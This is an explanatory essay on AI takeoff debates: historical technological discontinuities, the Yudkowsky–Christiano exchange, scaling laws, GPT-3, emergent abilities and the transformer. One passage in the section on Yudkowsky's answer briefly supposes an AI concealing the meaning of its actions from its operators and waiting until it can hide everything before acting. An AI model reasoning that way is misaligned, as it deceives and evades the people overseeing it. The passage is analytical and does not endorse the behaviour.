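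This reply treats simplicity as nearly the whole argument, which seems hasty. The zip fastener is simple, but nobody expected it to improve every other kind of work. The key insight argument concerns an idea that is simple, helps with almost all mental tasks, and arrives when the hardware and data are ready. Few if any past inventions meet all three conditions, so the rate of jumps among simple inventions is a poor guide. This also means that the argument's supporters have very little history to cite.

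The 2018 review also relied on a small search. AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' worth of progress. It called the base rate "extremely low" and described the question as open.

### The survey of past technologies

By April 2020, AI Impacts had a much larger collection, with 21 case studies and 38 trends. Its researchers gathered possible jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. They then chose measures for which they could find historical data. Because the researchers had deliberately looked for jumps, AI Impacts treats the frequency of jumps in this collection as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

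Twenty of the 38 trends contained a discontinuity of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. Many of these discontinuities occurred in sparse or noisy data, where a point far from the trend line is not very surprising. Twelve trends (32%) had a discontinuity of at least a hundred years that was a clear break from a clear trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) described the ten events responsible.

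| Event | Measure | Size in years | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Building in stone on a colossal scale |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's decision to build a far bigger ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Taking an existing land technology across an ocean |
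| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Another attempt, after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a gun that could frighten a distant city |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes gaining enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 | A busy crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
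| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | A newly discovered source of energy |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | About 500 | Rockets gaining enough range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

A new idea stands out in only two or three of these. The two ocean crossings show how a jump can happen without one. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. But planes had to get much faster and fly much farther before any could cross nonstop, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the transatlantic record all at once. AI could jump in the same way if it improved steadily at many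 things but couldn't do whole jobs until one last ability was good enough.

Nuclear weapons are the closest match to the key insight argument. Conventional explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power in roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace listed four features that might explain the jump: physicists had recently discovered fission, the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, the reaction needs a critical mass, and the weapon was already worth a gigantic effort by the time anyone understood it was possible. The last corresponds to premise 5, that the resources are already plentiful when someone has the idea.

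The superconductor supports the argument less well, although it also came from a surprising discovery. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled them out above about 30 kelvins (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. AI Impacts puts it 26 years ahead of the previous trend, which is a moderate jump. The large jump came the next year, when a related material worked above 90 kelvins, and by 1988 the record was about 125. An AI insight that followed this pattern would still be dramatic, but people watching the field would have a year's warning before the large jump.

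Grace noticed that these two cases followed major advances in basic science, and wondered whether such advances make jumps more likely. A list she looked at seemed to contain about 70 comparable advances in the 20th century, so about 3% were known to have led to jumps. But AI Impacts hadn't checked most of the others for jumps, and many of them, such as a better understanding of pulsars, didn't enable anyone to do anything new. She left open whether insights cause more jumps than steady improvement of known methods.

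### What the base rate can establish

The survey rules out the strongest skeptical position, that technology essentially never jumps. Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". This somewhat weakens the 2018 review, since its main objection to the key insight argument was that large discontinuities are rare.

It is much harder to turn the survey into a probability for AI, because the estimate depends on whether jumps are measured against time or against progress. Clear jumps of at least a hundred years' progress occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year, or about 2% over twenty years. But they accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. If AI still has a long way to go and is advancing quickly, the 14% figure is probably the better starting point. However, even 2% may be too high because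 of how the trends were selected.

Discontinuities were also more common in trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked roughly how well a product did its job, and AI Impacts counted no jump of a hundred years in any of them. This supports Christiano's expectation that progress is smoother in whatever people want, although six trends is a small sample.

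Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, were about AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition and helped persuade the field to adopt deep learning. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend, but the competition had only two years of earlier results, too few to be confident what the trend was.

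How far an advance is ahead of the trend also depends on the shape of the curve being extrapolated. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if one expects ships to grow along a straight line or at a constant percentage rate. But the growth of British warships had been accelerating, and on a curve fitted to that acceleration the same ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. If people already expect AI to accelerate, a very large advance might not count as a discontinuity.

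A base rate is therefore a reason to give an unexplained claim of a huge jump a fairly low starting probability, but it isn't evidence about whether intelligence has an undiscovered principle. If there were good evidence for such a principle, a starting probability of 2% wouldn't be a serious obstacle. Evidence ten times as likely if the jump is coming as if it isn't would raise that probability to about 17%.

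### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky mainly objected that Christiano's essay treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it, and that Christiano then required every argument for a jump to overcome that default. Yudkowsky imagined an opposite essay that assumed a fast takeoff and found reasons to doubt each argument for a slow one. His objection is partly fair as a criticism of the passages on secret sauce, which appealed to history without going through many cases. AI Impacts' survey provides some of the missing support.

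Yudkowsky's best-known objection was that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's intelligence. In the same answer he argued that an AI's surroundings can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in results. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has reason to wait, because they would catch it, while one that can hide everything has reason to act. He also pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when regulators take far longer than either. He said that these were counterexamples to an inference, and that his view didn't depend on any one of them.

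The objection about the 20 insights is correct, but it doesn't address part of Christiano's position. When Yudkowsky asked whether a dangerous AI must have a predecessor containing 90% of the same technology, Christiano said he had no strong view. He claimed that earlier systems would be able to do practically the same things, so if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month. Counting insights doesn't refute this claim, because it is about the systems' performance rather than their technology.

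In a later exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that starts working only when somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network in a manageable range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he thought it rarely happens to the best systems in a field, because their builders have already found the easy improvements. Many researchers have seen a program go from useless to good after one change. That experience may make the key insight argument feel more plausible than it should, since the change was usually something other people already knew.

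Yudkowsky granted that AI might first become general in a crude form, but denied that it would then improve slowly. If the first result was exciting enough, somebody might put a hundred times more compute into the system, and it might become very powerful long before the economy had adjusted. So a crude first version would prevent a jump only if the field also had too little room left for anyone to scale it up that quickly.

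Christiano estimated spending on AI research and development at about $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions before general AI. He argued that nobody could then suddenly outspend the rest of the field, as DeepMind had done in Go. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky replied that the money might be going to the wrong place. He argued that Christiano could be right only if nobody could spend a billion dollars on the true path to general AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. That would mean the path contained no valuable secret known to only a few people, and he said the history of technology is full of such secrets. A reader objected that Christiano needed to rule out only one enormous secret, because many medium-sized secrets that different companies discover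 at different times would still add up to fairly smooth growth. This reader seems to be right, so the dispute again depends on how the value of insights is distributed, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008.

### The proposed precedents

Christiano had asked for examples, and Yudkowsky cited the Wright Flyer, the first nuclear pile, Bitcoin, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer, in addition to humans and chimpanzees, AlphaGo and nuclear weapons.

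No slower powered airplane flew before the Wright Flyer, so among powered airplanes it had no crude working predecessor. Yudkowsky credited its success to the Wrights' attention to stability and their use of a wind tunnel. But the Flyer was itself crude. Planes at first flew only hundreds of feet, and AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. If the key insight resembled the Flyer, AI would suddenly be able to do something new but would take years to do it well.

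The first pile did have a predecessor. Yudkowsky granted that a pile just short of critical had existed an hour earlier, and pointed out that it was no use as a source of power. Which description is better depends on the measure. With a multiplication factor *k* below 1, each starting neutron leads to an average of

1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons in total

before the chain dies out, counting the first. That is 10 neutrons at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Anyone who measured the number of neutrons could see the threshold coming, which is how Fermi could predict the layer that would cross it. Someone who looked only for useful power would have seen nothing. In either case, the last layer was more of the same material, so the pile is a good example of a threshold and a poor one of a missing idea.

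Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier cryptocurrency that had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and a tenth of its transactions. He treated its absence as typical, and said the same of Amazon, since no earlier company with 95% of its founder's ideas had a tenth of Amazon's market value. These are good counterexamples to the idea that nearly complete copies get nearly complete results, but weaker evidence that such copies are much less capable. Online retailers and currencies both benefit from already being widely used, so a slightly worse rival can do nearly the same things and still get almost none of the business.

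Yudkowsky himself mentioned e-gold, an earlier, cruder form of digital money that governments had been able to suppress. Bitcoin's design solved that problem. But Bitcoin began in 2009 and took about twelve years to reach a market value of a trillion dollars, so its impact grew much more gradually than the key insight argument requires.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best of the examples from AI. It had an obvious working predecessor, the first AlphaFold. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2's accuracy still shocked specialists who had seen the earlier program, and that it was good enough to start replacing other methods, which its predecessor wasn't. Christiano didn't know what the program was useful for or how many people had worked on the problem, and he guessed that its value was fairly small, but a small value wouldn't reduce the gain in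 accuracy.

Yudkowsky attributed AlphaFold 2 to many existing pieces that only DeepMind knew how to combine. On that account, AlphaFold 2 is evidence that a skilled team can get far ahead by assembling a complicated system. It fits the many-components view at least as well as the key insight argument, provided the parts multiply one another's value.

The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, comes closest to a single decisive insight, but other language models already worked before it. Yudkowsky asked whether it would cause a jump on graphs of performance against model size. Christiano expected a significant improvement but not a huge one compared with building larger models, and admitted that he had only one good graph in mind.

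None of the five examples shows one new idea quickly taking a heavily funded field from weak to very strong. Nuclear weapons come closer, but physicists had the essential idea several years before anyone built a bomb. Yudkowsky could reply that he was looking for sharp changes in results, whatever caused them, and most of his examples meet that standard.

### Which field, and which measure

Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky compared the money spent on the Wright Flyer with all the money spent on machines for travel, and the money spent on the first nuclear reactor with all military research. By that measure, both were odd prototypes at the edge of enormous industries, and general AI could be one too. Christiano could answer that the relevant fields were powered flight and nuclear fission, which were both small. The historical cases don't settle how broadly to define the field. Christiano's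 comparison is better if investors in 2021 were already funding nearly every plausible route to general AI, and Yudkowsky's is better if they were mostly funding versions of one popular approach.

A similar problem came up with GPT-3. In the discussion below Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange, Matthew Barnett plotted language models' scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, and estimated that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern replied that hardly anyone cared about that score, and that people were impressed because GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. Gwern added that nobody had used the trend to predict how large a model would have to be to do this.

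Barnett and Gwern both had good points, since people could predict the score fairly well but not what it would mean in practice. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, suggested why a smooth trend might still surprise people. An ability such as arithmetic may improve continuously as models grow, but developers train only a few large models, each much bigger than the last. Scores can therefore rise from almost zero to half of the maximum between one model and the next, without developers having discovered anything new about intelligence.

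Yudkowsky said it wouldn't much contradict his view if the decisive technology first appeared without a big jump on existing tasks, and instead did well on unpopular tasks where it improved faster with scale. That could well happen, but it makes his position harder to test. Smooth progress on existing tasks would be weak evidence against a key insight until people had also checked the tasks nobody was measuring yet.

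Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet, partly because both expected most trends to continue in the near future. They eventually disagreed about whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%. He suspected that theorem proving still lacked an enabling method, as Go had before neural networks were combined with search, though he added that somebody might already have published it. Christiano, who planned to extrapolate from existing results, started below 4% and later moved to about 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores by solving five of the six problems. The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, and Christiano had said in advance that it would surprise him.

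## 2019 to 2022: the bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Christiano and AI Impacts doubted that any one idea would be decisive. Between 2019 and 2022, many more people came to favor a different reply, that researchers already have the methods and mostly need more compute. They accept premise 1, that a few general principles account for most of intelligence, but reject premise 2, that at least one of those principles is undiscovered.

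### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have eventually proved the most effective, by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which researchers overlook when they work as if they will always have today's computers. With a fixed computer, almost the only way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helps at first, and researchers enjoy it, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation eventually does much better.

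Sutton gave four examples:

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive search on special hardware, which beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game, to avoid searching | Search combined with learning from self-play, some 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, then deep learning |
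| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Neural networks with very few built-in assumptions |

Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. AlphaGo Zero used both. A program that searches can examine more possibilities on a faster computer, and one that learns can absorb more data, without anyone having to add knowledge.

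Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. So he agreed with Minsky and Hanson that a mind holds an enormous amount of messy content, but disagreed with them about whether people have to supply it piece by piece.

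The chess example is ambiguous. Stockfish 8 could probably have matched Kasparov on a 1994 PC, so better software could eventually replace most of the supercomputer's processing power. Sutton also chose his four cases and didn't look for fields where extra computation had achieved little. Still, his account of speech and vision is hard to dispute, because these are large fields where many capable people had tried building in human knowledge for decades.

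### Brooks's reply

In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied six days later that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. His best example was convolution, the technique behind the vision networks that Sutton praised. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a dog looks like in each corner. People designed this into the network, and Brooks thought that making a network learn it from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

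Brooks made the same point about data. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, because stop signs are red. Networks lacked the human ability to recognize a color under different lighting. If engineers fixed this by collecting and labeling a huge new set of images, Brooks would count that as building in knowledge too. People also had to choose the network's design and training method.

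Brooks added that Sutton underestimated the constraints on computation. Chips were improving more slowly than before, and a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20.

Brooks was right that the successful methods in Sutton's essay all contain human design, and the essay itself lists convolution among what vision networks still use. But the newer methods contain much less human design than the ones they replaced. Convolution is one assumption that applies to any image, whereas earlier vision programs needed separate ideas for edges, shapes and textures. Brooks's objection about cost mattered less over the next few years than he expected, because companies spent far more money and bought many more chips.

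Most of Brooks's reply doesn't support the key insight argument, since it describes many modest human contributions to design, data and training. But he also pointed out that a person may need a handful of examples where a network needs billions, and his conclusion that "something is missing" does support the argument.

### What ten times the compute buys

Sutton's lesson was qualitative. Ten months later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how much computation improves a language model. The researchers, from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, trained many transformers of different sizes on web text and looked for a formula that predicted the results.

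A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If it always gave the right token a probability of 10%, its loss would be about 2.3, and at 50% it would be about 0.7.

Kaplan and colleagues found that when they divided compute well between the size of the model and the amount of text, the loss followed a power law:

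Loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050

Here *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. The formula gives these values:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model about five times larger on only twice as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers shifted this split towards more text.

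The returns diminished steeply but very regularly. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the curve showed no sign of flattening within that range. One might have expected it to flatten at some point if language models had lacked a principle they needed to keep improving.

The details of the design also seemed to matter little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, though this gap is a bit larger than it sounds, because by the same formula closing it would take about 1.8 times the compute. But changing the shape of a transformer doesn't test a really different design. When Kaplan and colleagues trained an older type of network, the LSTM, it did as well as the transformer on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

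Nobody had a good theory of why the law holds. Kaplan and colleagues called the relation with compute "especially mysterious" and warned that without a theory it is hard to know when to trust the law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats scaling laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that their own formulas would contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly to support the predicted loss.

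### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI tested the trend with GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. The design was the same except that some layers let each token draw on only part of the preceding text, which saves computation. The team also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, to measure the effect of size alone.

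The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with little or no deviation, but people were more interested in what GPT-3 could do without further training. Earlier language models usually had to be trained on thousands of labeled examples of each new task. GPT-3 could often do a new task with a few dozen examples placed at the start of its input and no change to its parameters. It continued the text, and the examples showed it what kind of continuation to produce.

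On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 86% right, compared with 68% for the best earlier system. It answered 71% of trivia questions from memory, slightly more than a system that had trained on such questions and could look things up. It solved 65% of analogy problems from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, on which applicants had averaged 57%. But it did worse than specially trained models on several reading and reasoning tests, and it could almost never spell a word backwards.

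The arithmetic results are the most relevant to the question of jumps. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The full GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition, 94% on three-digit subtraction and about 25% on four-digit problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model can't have memorized most of the answers. It also made mistakes a person might make, such as failing to carry a 1.

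Nobody had added a method for arithmetic to the larger model. Translation, trivia, analogies and arithmetic improved together because the same model got bigger. This counts against the older form of the many-components view, in which people have to build or enter each ability separately.

### Two versions of the scaling hypothesis

Gwern is the pen name of Gwern Branwen, the writer who argued that the standard text-prediction score missed what was new about GPT-3. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis.

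The strong version of the scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable design that applies fairly uniformly to different problems, they can just train ever larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behavior will appear because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on so many tasks. Gwern compared this to the finding that human brains look like scaled-up primate brains.

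Gwern attributed the weak version of the scaling hypothesis to DeepMind. In this version, no special ingredient separates humans from rodents, and general AI needs roughly the modules of a mammal's brain, such as those for memory, exploration and modeling the world. Researchers still have to invent these modules one at a time, though each improves with compute.

Only the strong version rejects premise 2 outright. The weak version is close to the many-components view with a large computing budget, and it leaves room for a surprise at the end, when somebody puts the modules together. In the many-components view, abilities come from separate parts, so progress in one field needn't help another, and the pace depends on how many people are working on the parts. In the strong version, abilities come from one scalable method, so they should tend to rise together, at a pace that depends mostly on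 spending and chips.

Gwern explained why predicting text would produce intelligence by describing learning as a series of stages. A model first learns which letters are common, then which strings of letters are words, then which words tend to occur together. After that, it can reduce its errors only by learning things that are harder to learn and less often useful. For example, a sentence might say that a woman called Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random does only very slightly worse, on average over all text, than one that always gets it right, because such pronouns make up so little of the text. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or following an argument, affects the average even less. So the last small reductions in error may require most of what people call understanding.

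Gwern admitted that this argument had never convinced him by itself, and compared it to AIXI, which is also intelligent in theory. Learning to reason this way might have needed more text than exists, or a model too large for anyone to build. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving at a price companies could afford. By his figures, training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, and cost around $5 million.

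He also thought that OpenAI had gained an advantage from believing something its rivals didn't. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, said the ideas for large neural networks already existed, and that people lacked data, compute and the conviction that the combination would work. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that technology is full of valuable secrets known to only a few people, although the secret in this case was that the existing ideas were enough. Believing this gave OpenAI a real but limited lead. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about AlphaGo Zero, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else.

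The strong version therefore doesn't guarantee slow progress. Whoever believes it before the rest of the field can suddenly outspend everyone else, and to outsiders the result could look much like the discovery of a key insight.

### Abrupt skills

Scaling could also cause surprises if abilities appear suddenly as models grow, even while their loss falls smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this and compared it to steady overall economic growth, which doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

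Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. As models get larger, the score stays near the level of random guessing and then rises sharply. On a test of 57 school and professional subjects, models trained with around 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. Some techniques followed the same pattern. For example, asking a model to write out its steps before answering a math problem helped only when the model was very large.

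The case most relevant to the key insight argument is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example. According to Wei and colleagues, the GPT-3 team suggested that this might be because the model reads only from left to right or because it was trained to predict the next token, and proposed a different design as a remedy. Google's PaLM later did better than chance. It kept the left-to-right design but used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

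So experts had examined a failure and concluded that the method might lack something, but a bigger model turned out to be enough. This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring a missing idea from a task that AI can't yet do. It doesn't show that the proposed change was useless, since another design might have reached the same score with much less compute.

### Are the jumps artifacts of scoring?

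Some of the abruptness comes from how researchers score answers. If a problem has a five-digit answer, the model must get every digit right, and its errors are independent, then the product rule applies again. As accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model's accuracy on each digit improves in equal steps, but someone who looks only at complete answers sees almost nothing and then a rapid rise.

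Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such effects explain emergent abilities generally. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous measures create the apparent jumps, while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change. Wei and colleagues had already found some evidence for this on six tasks, where the probability that small models assigned to the right answer was improving even while their scores stayed close to chance. But they thought this explanation incomplete, because sudden rises also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to produce a chain of correct steps.

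Du and colleagues tested the claim in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They took models at different points during training and scored them on two multiple-choice exams in three ways. One was ordinary accuracy and another was the probability the model gave to the right option. The third was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options. With four options, a model that gives each of them 25% gets

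(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and a perfect model gets 0. On all three measures, the models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. So a continuous measure did not remove the threshold.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests another reason for jumps. It compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. In tests on adding numbers longer than those seen in training, the models fell into distinct groups, some much better than others, with few in between. The groups remained when exact matching was replaced with a continuous measure, the model's worst error on any single token. If larger models are more likely to end up in the better group, the average over many training runs could rise smoothly while any one run appears to jump. Developers train their largest models only once, so they would see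 the jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the examples but wrong that scoring explains all of them. Either way, the dispute matters less for takeoff than people sometimes suggest. If a user needs a completely correct answer, completely correct answers are the right thing to count, and a sudden rise in them has real consequences. A better measure would mainly give more warning of that rise. Nobody had to discover a new principle in any of these cases, so such a jump is evidence for a threshold and not for a key insight.

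The strong version of the scaling hypothesis is hard to test. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) divide the hypothesis differently from Gwern. Their weak version says only that errors fall as a power law of compute, which experiments could refute. Their strong version adds that new abilities appear unexpectedly, and they argue that nothing could refute this because it doesn't say which abilities will appear or when. Their argument is fair, although a long series of much larger models with no new abilities would surely have persuaded most people to abandon the hypothesis.

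### "Subhumanly shallow"

Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the scaling hypothesis, largely because Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work at OpenAI, had more or less predicted it. But Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get human-level ability just by enlarging the same design, an approach he called "Stack More Layers". In a late 2021 dialogue about what such models lacked, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that AI had found "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking" and could soon do more of it than all of humanity. He thought GPT-3 had read far more about economics than most people, but that this was about as relevant to doing science as a calculator's skill at arithmetic.

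When Ngo asked what deeper thinking would involve, Yudkowsky mentioned discarding the assumptions behind earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and doing so in unfamiliar fields where nobody could supply a billion training examples. He kept the list vague because he didn't want to help AI developers.

Ngo had trouble finding a test. He asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky answered that a model could do this by repeating arguments it had read, without any ability to do science. He also said that when AI does something earlier than expected, people should conclude partly that AI is better than they thought and partly that the task needed less depth. That is reasonable, but it means people can count almost any single success as shallow afterwards.

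He thought a GPT-5 with GPT-3's design, but more layers and more training, largely wouldn't write correct science papers. However, he couldn't quite rule out a skillful scientist that thinks "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour".

Mathematics has been the clearest test so far. Ngo predicted that it was like Go, and that AI could do it shallowly with some new techniques. Yudkowsky agreed that it was probably shallower than science, but pointed out that "Go has fallen and Math has not". By the end of 2026, AI had solved research problems that had been open for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only rearrange sentences they have read. These results are a less direct test of scaling alone, because developers had also added reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers by writing out long chains of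 reasoning.

### The ideas that scaling needed

A more basic objection is that scaling works only after someone has found something worth scaling. Gwern and Sutton both allowed for such an enabling idea. Gwern's definition of the strong scaling hypothesis begins "once we find a scalable architecture", and Sutton wrote that the change in speech recognition came when computation was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use".

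So premise 2 could have been true in 2010 and false by 2020. Perhaps AI lacked a key insight for most of its history, and researchers didn't at first recognize it when they found it. Gwern disagreed, writing that older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, would probably have worked too, and that transformers mostly made training cheaper. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, only partly supports this, because the LSTMs made worse use of long passages. A large enough difference in cost can also matter as much as a difference in how the networks work, if it determines whether anyone can afford to train the model.

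### The hypothesis by 2026

Many people at first thought GPT-3 proved very little. Gwern's 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the usual reaction was disappointment at moderate gains from a model over a hundred times larger. The skeptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* was badly wrong in forecasting that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that their progress in abstract reasoning would not amount to much.

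Gwern underestimated how strongly people would respond. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, but within a few years all the leading laboratories were training very large transformers. He also asked whether people would soon be discussing models that were a hundred times larger, trained on video and images as well as text, and used as the core of agents that plan and learn by reinforcement. An editor answered "Roughly, yes" in a note from October 2025.

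The systems of 2026 use far more compute than GPT-3 did, but they also depend on better data, more efficient designs and new kinds of training, so their success doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough. Still, a design from 2017 took AI much further than most researchers expected, which leaves a smaller gap for any missing idea to fill. Sutton was not convinced that language models were the right thing to scale, and by 2025 he had become one of their critics.

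## 2017 to 2025: was the transformer such an insight?

The scaling hypothesis depends on a design worth scaling, and since about 2018 that design has been the transformer. If AI has already had one key insight, the transformer is the obvious candidate. Yudkowsky cited it as a precedent in 2021, when he and Christiano could only guess how large an advance it had been. Researchers have since tried to measure the size of that advance and have built rival designs, which give some idea of how easily AI could have progressed without the transformer.

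Google researchers designed the transformer for translation. The best translation programs at the time were recurrent networks, often long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text as a list of numbers. It calculates each new summary from the previous one and the next token, so it can't start on the thousandth summary until it has finished the first 999. This makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Information from the first token must also be preserved through 999 updates to affect the thousandth summary.

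### Queries, keys and values

Self-attention avoids both problems by letting every token draw directly on every other. As Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Attention Is All You Need*, the network turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what would be useful to know at that point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token can supply, and the value is the information itself. To update a token, the network takes four steps:

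1. It multiplies the token's query by each token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A close match gets a high score.
2. It divides every score by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key.
3. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1. This operation is called softmax.
4. It adds up all the values in proportion to their weights.

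For a whole text at once, the formula is

Attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row for each token's query, key and value.

In the sentence "The cat spilled the milk because it was clumsy", the query for "it" might score 3 against the key for "cat", 1 against "milk" and 0 against "spilled". If we ignore the other words, softmax turns these scores into weights of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the updated "it" consists mostly of information from "cat". Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values until the network predicts well, without anyone writing a rule about pronouns.

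The division by √*d* keeps training from stalling, though it looks like a detail. Without it, unrelated queries and keys of 64 numbers each can easily produce scores of around 8, and *e*^8 is about 3,000, so one token would get nearly all the weight. The usual small adjustments made in training would then hardly change anything.

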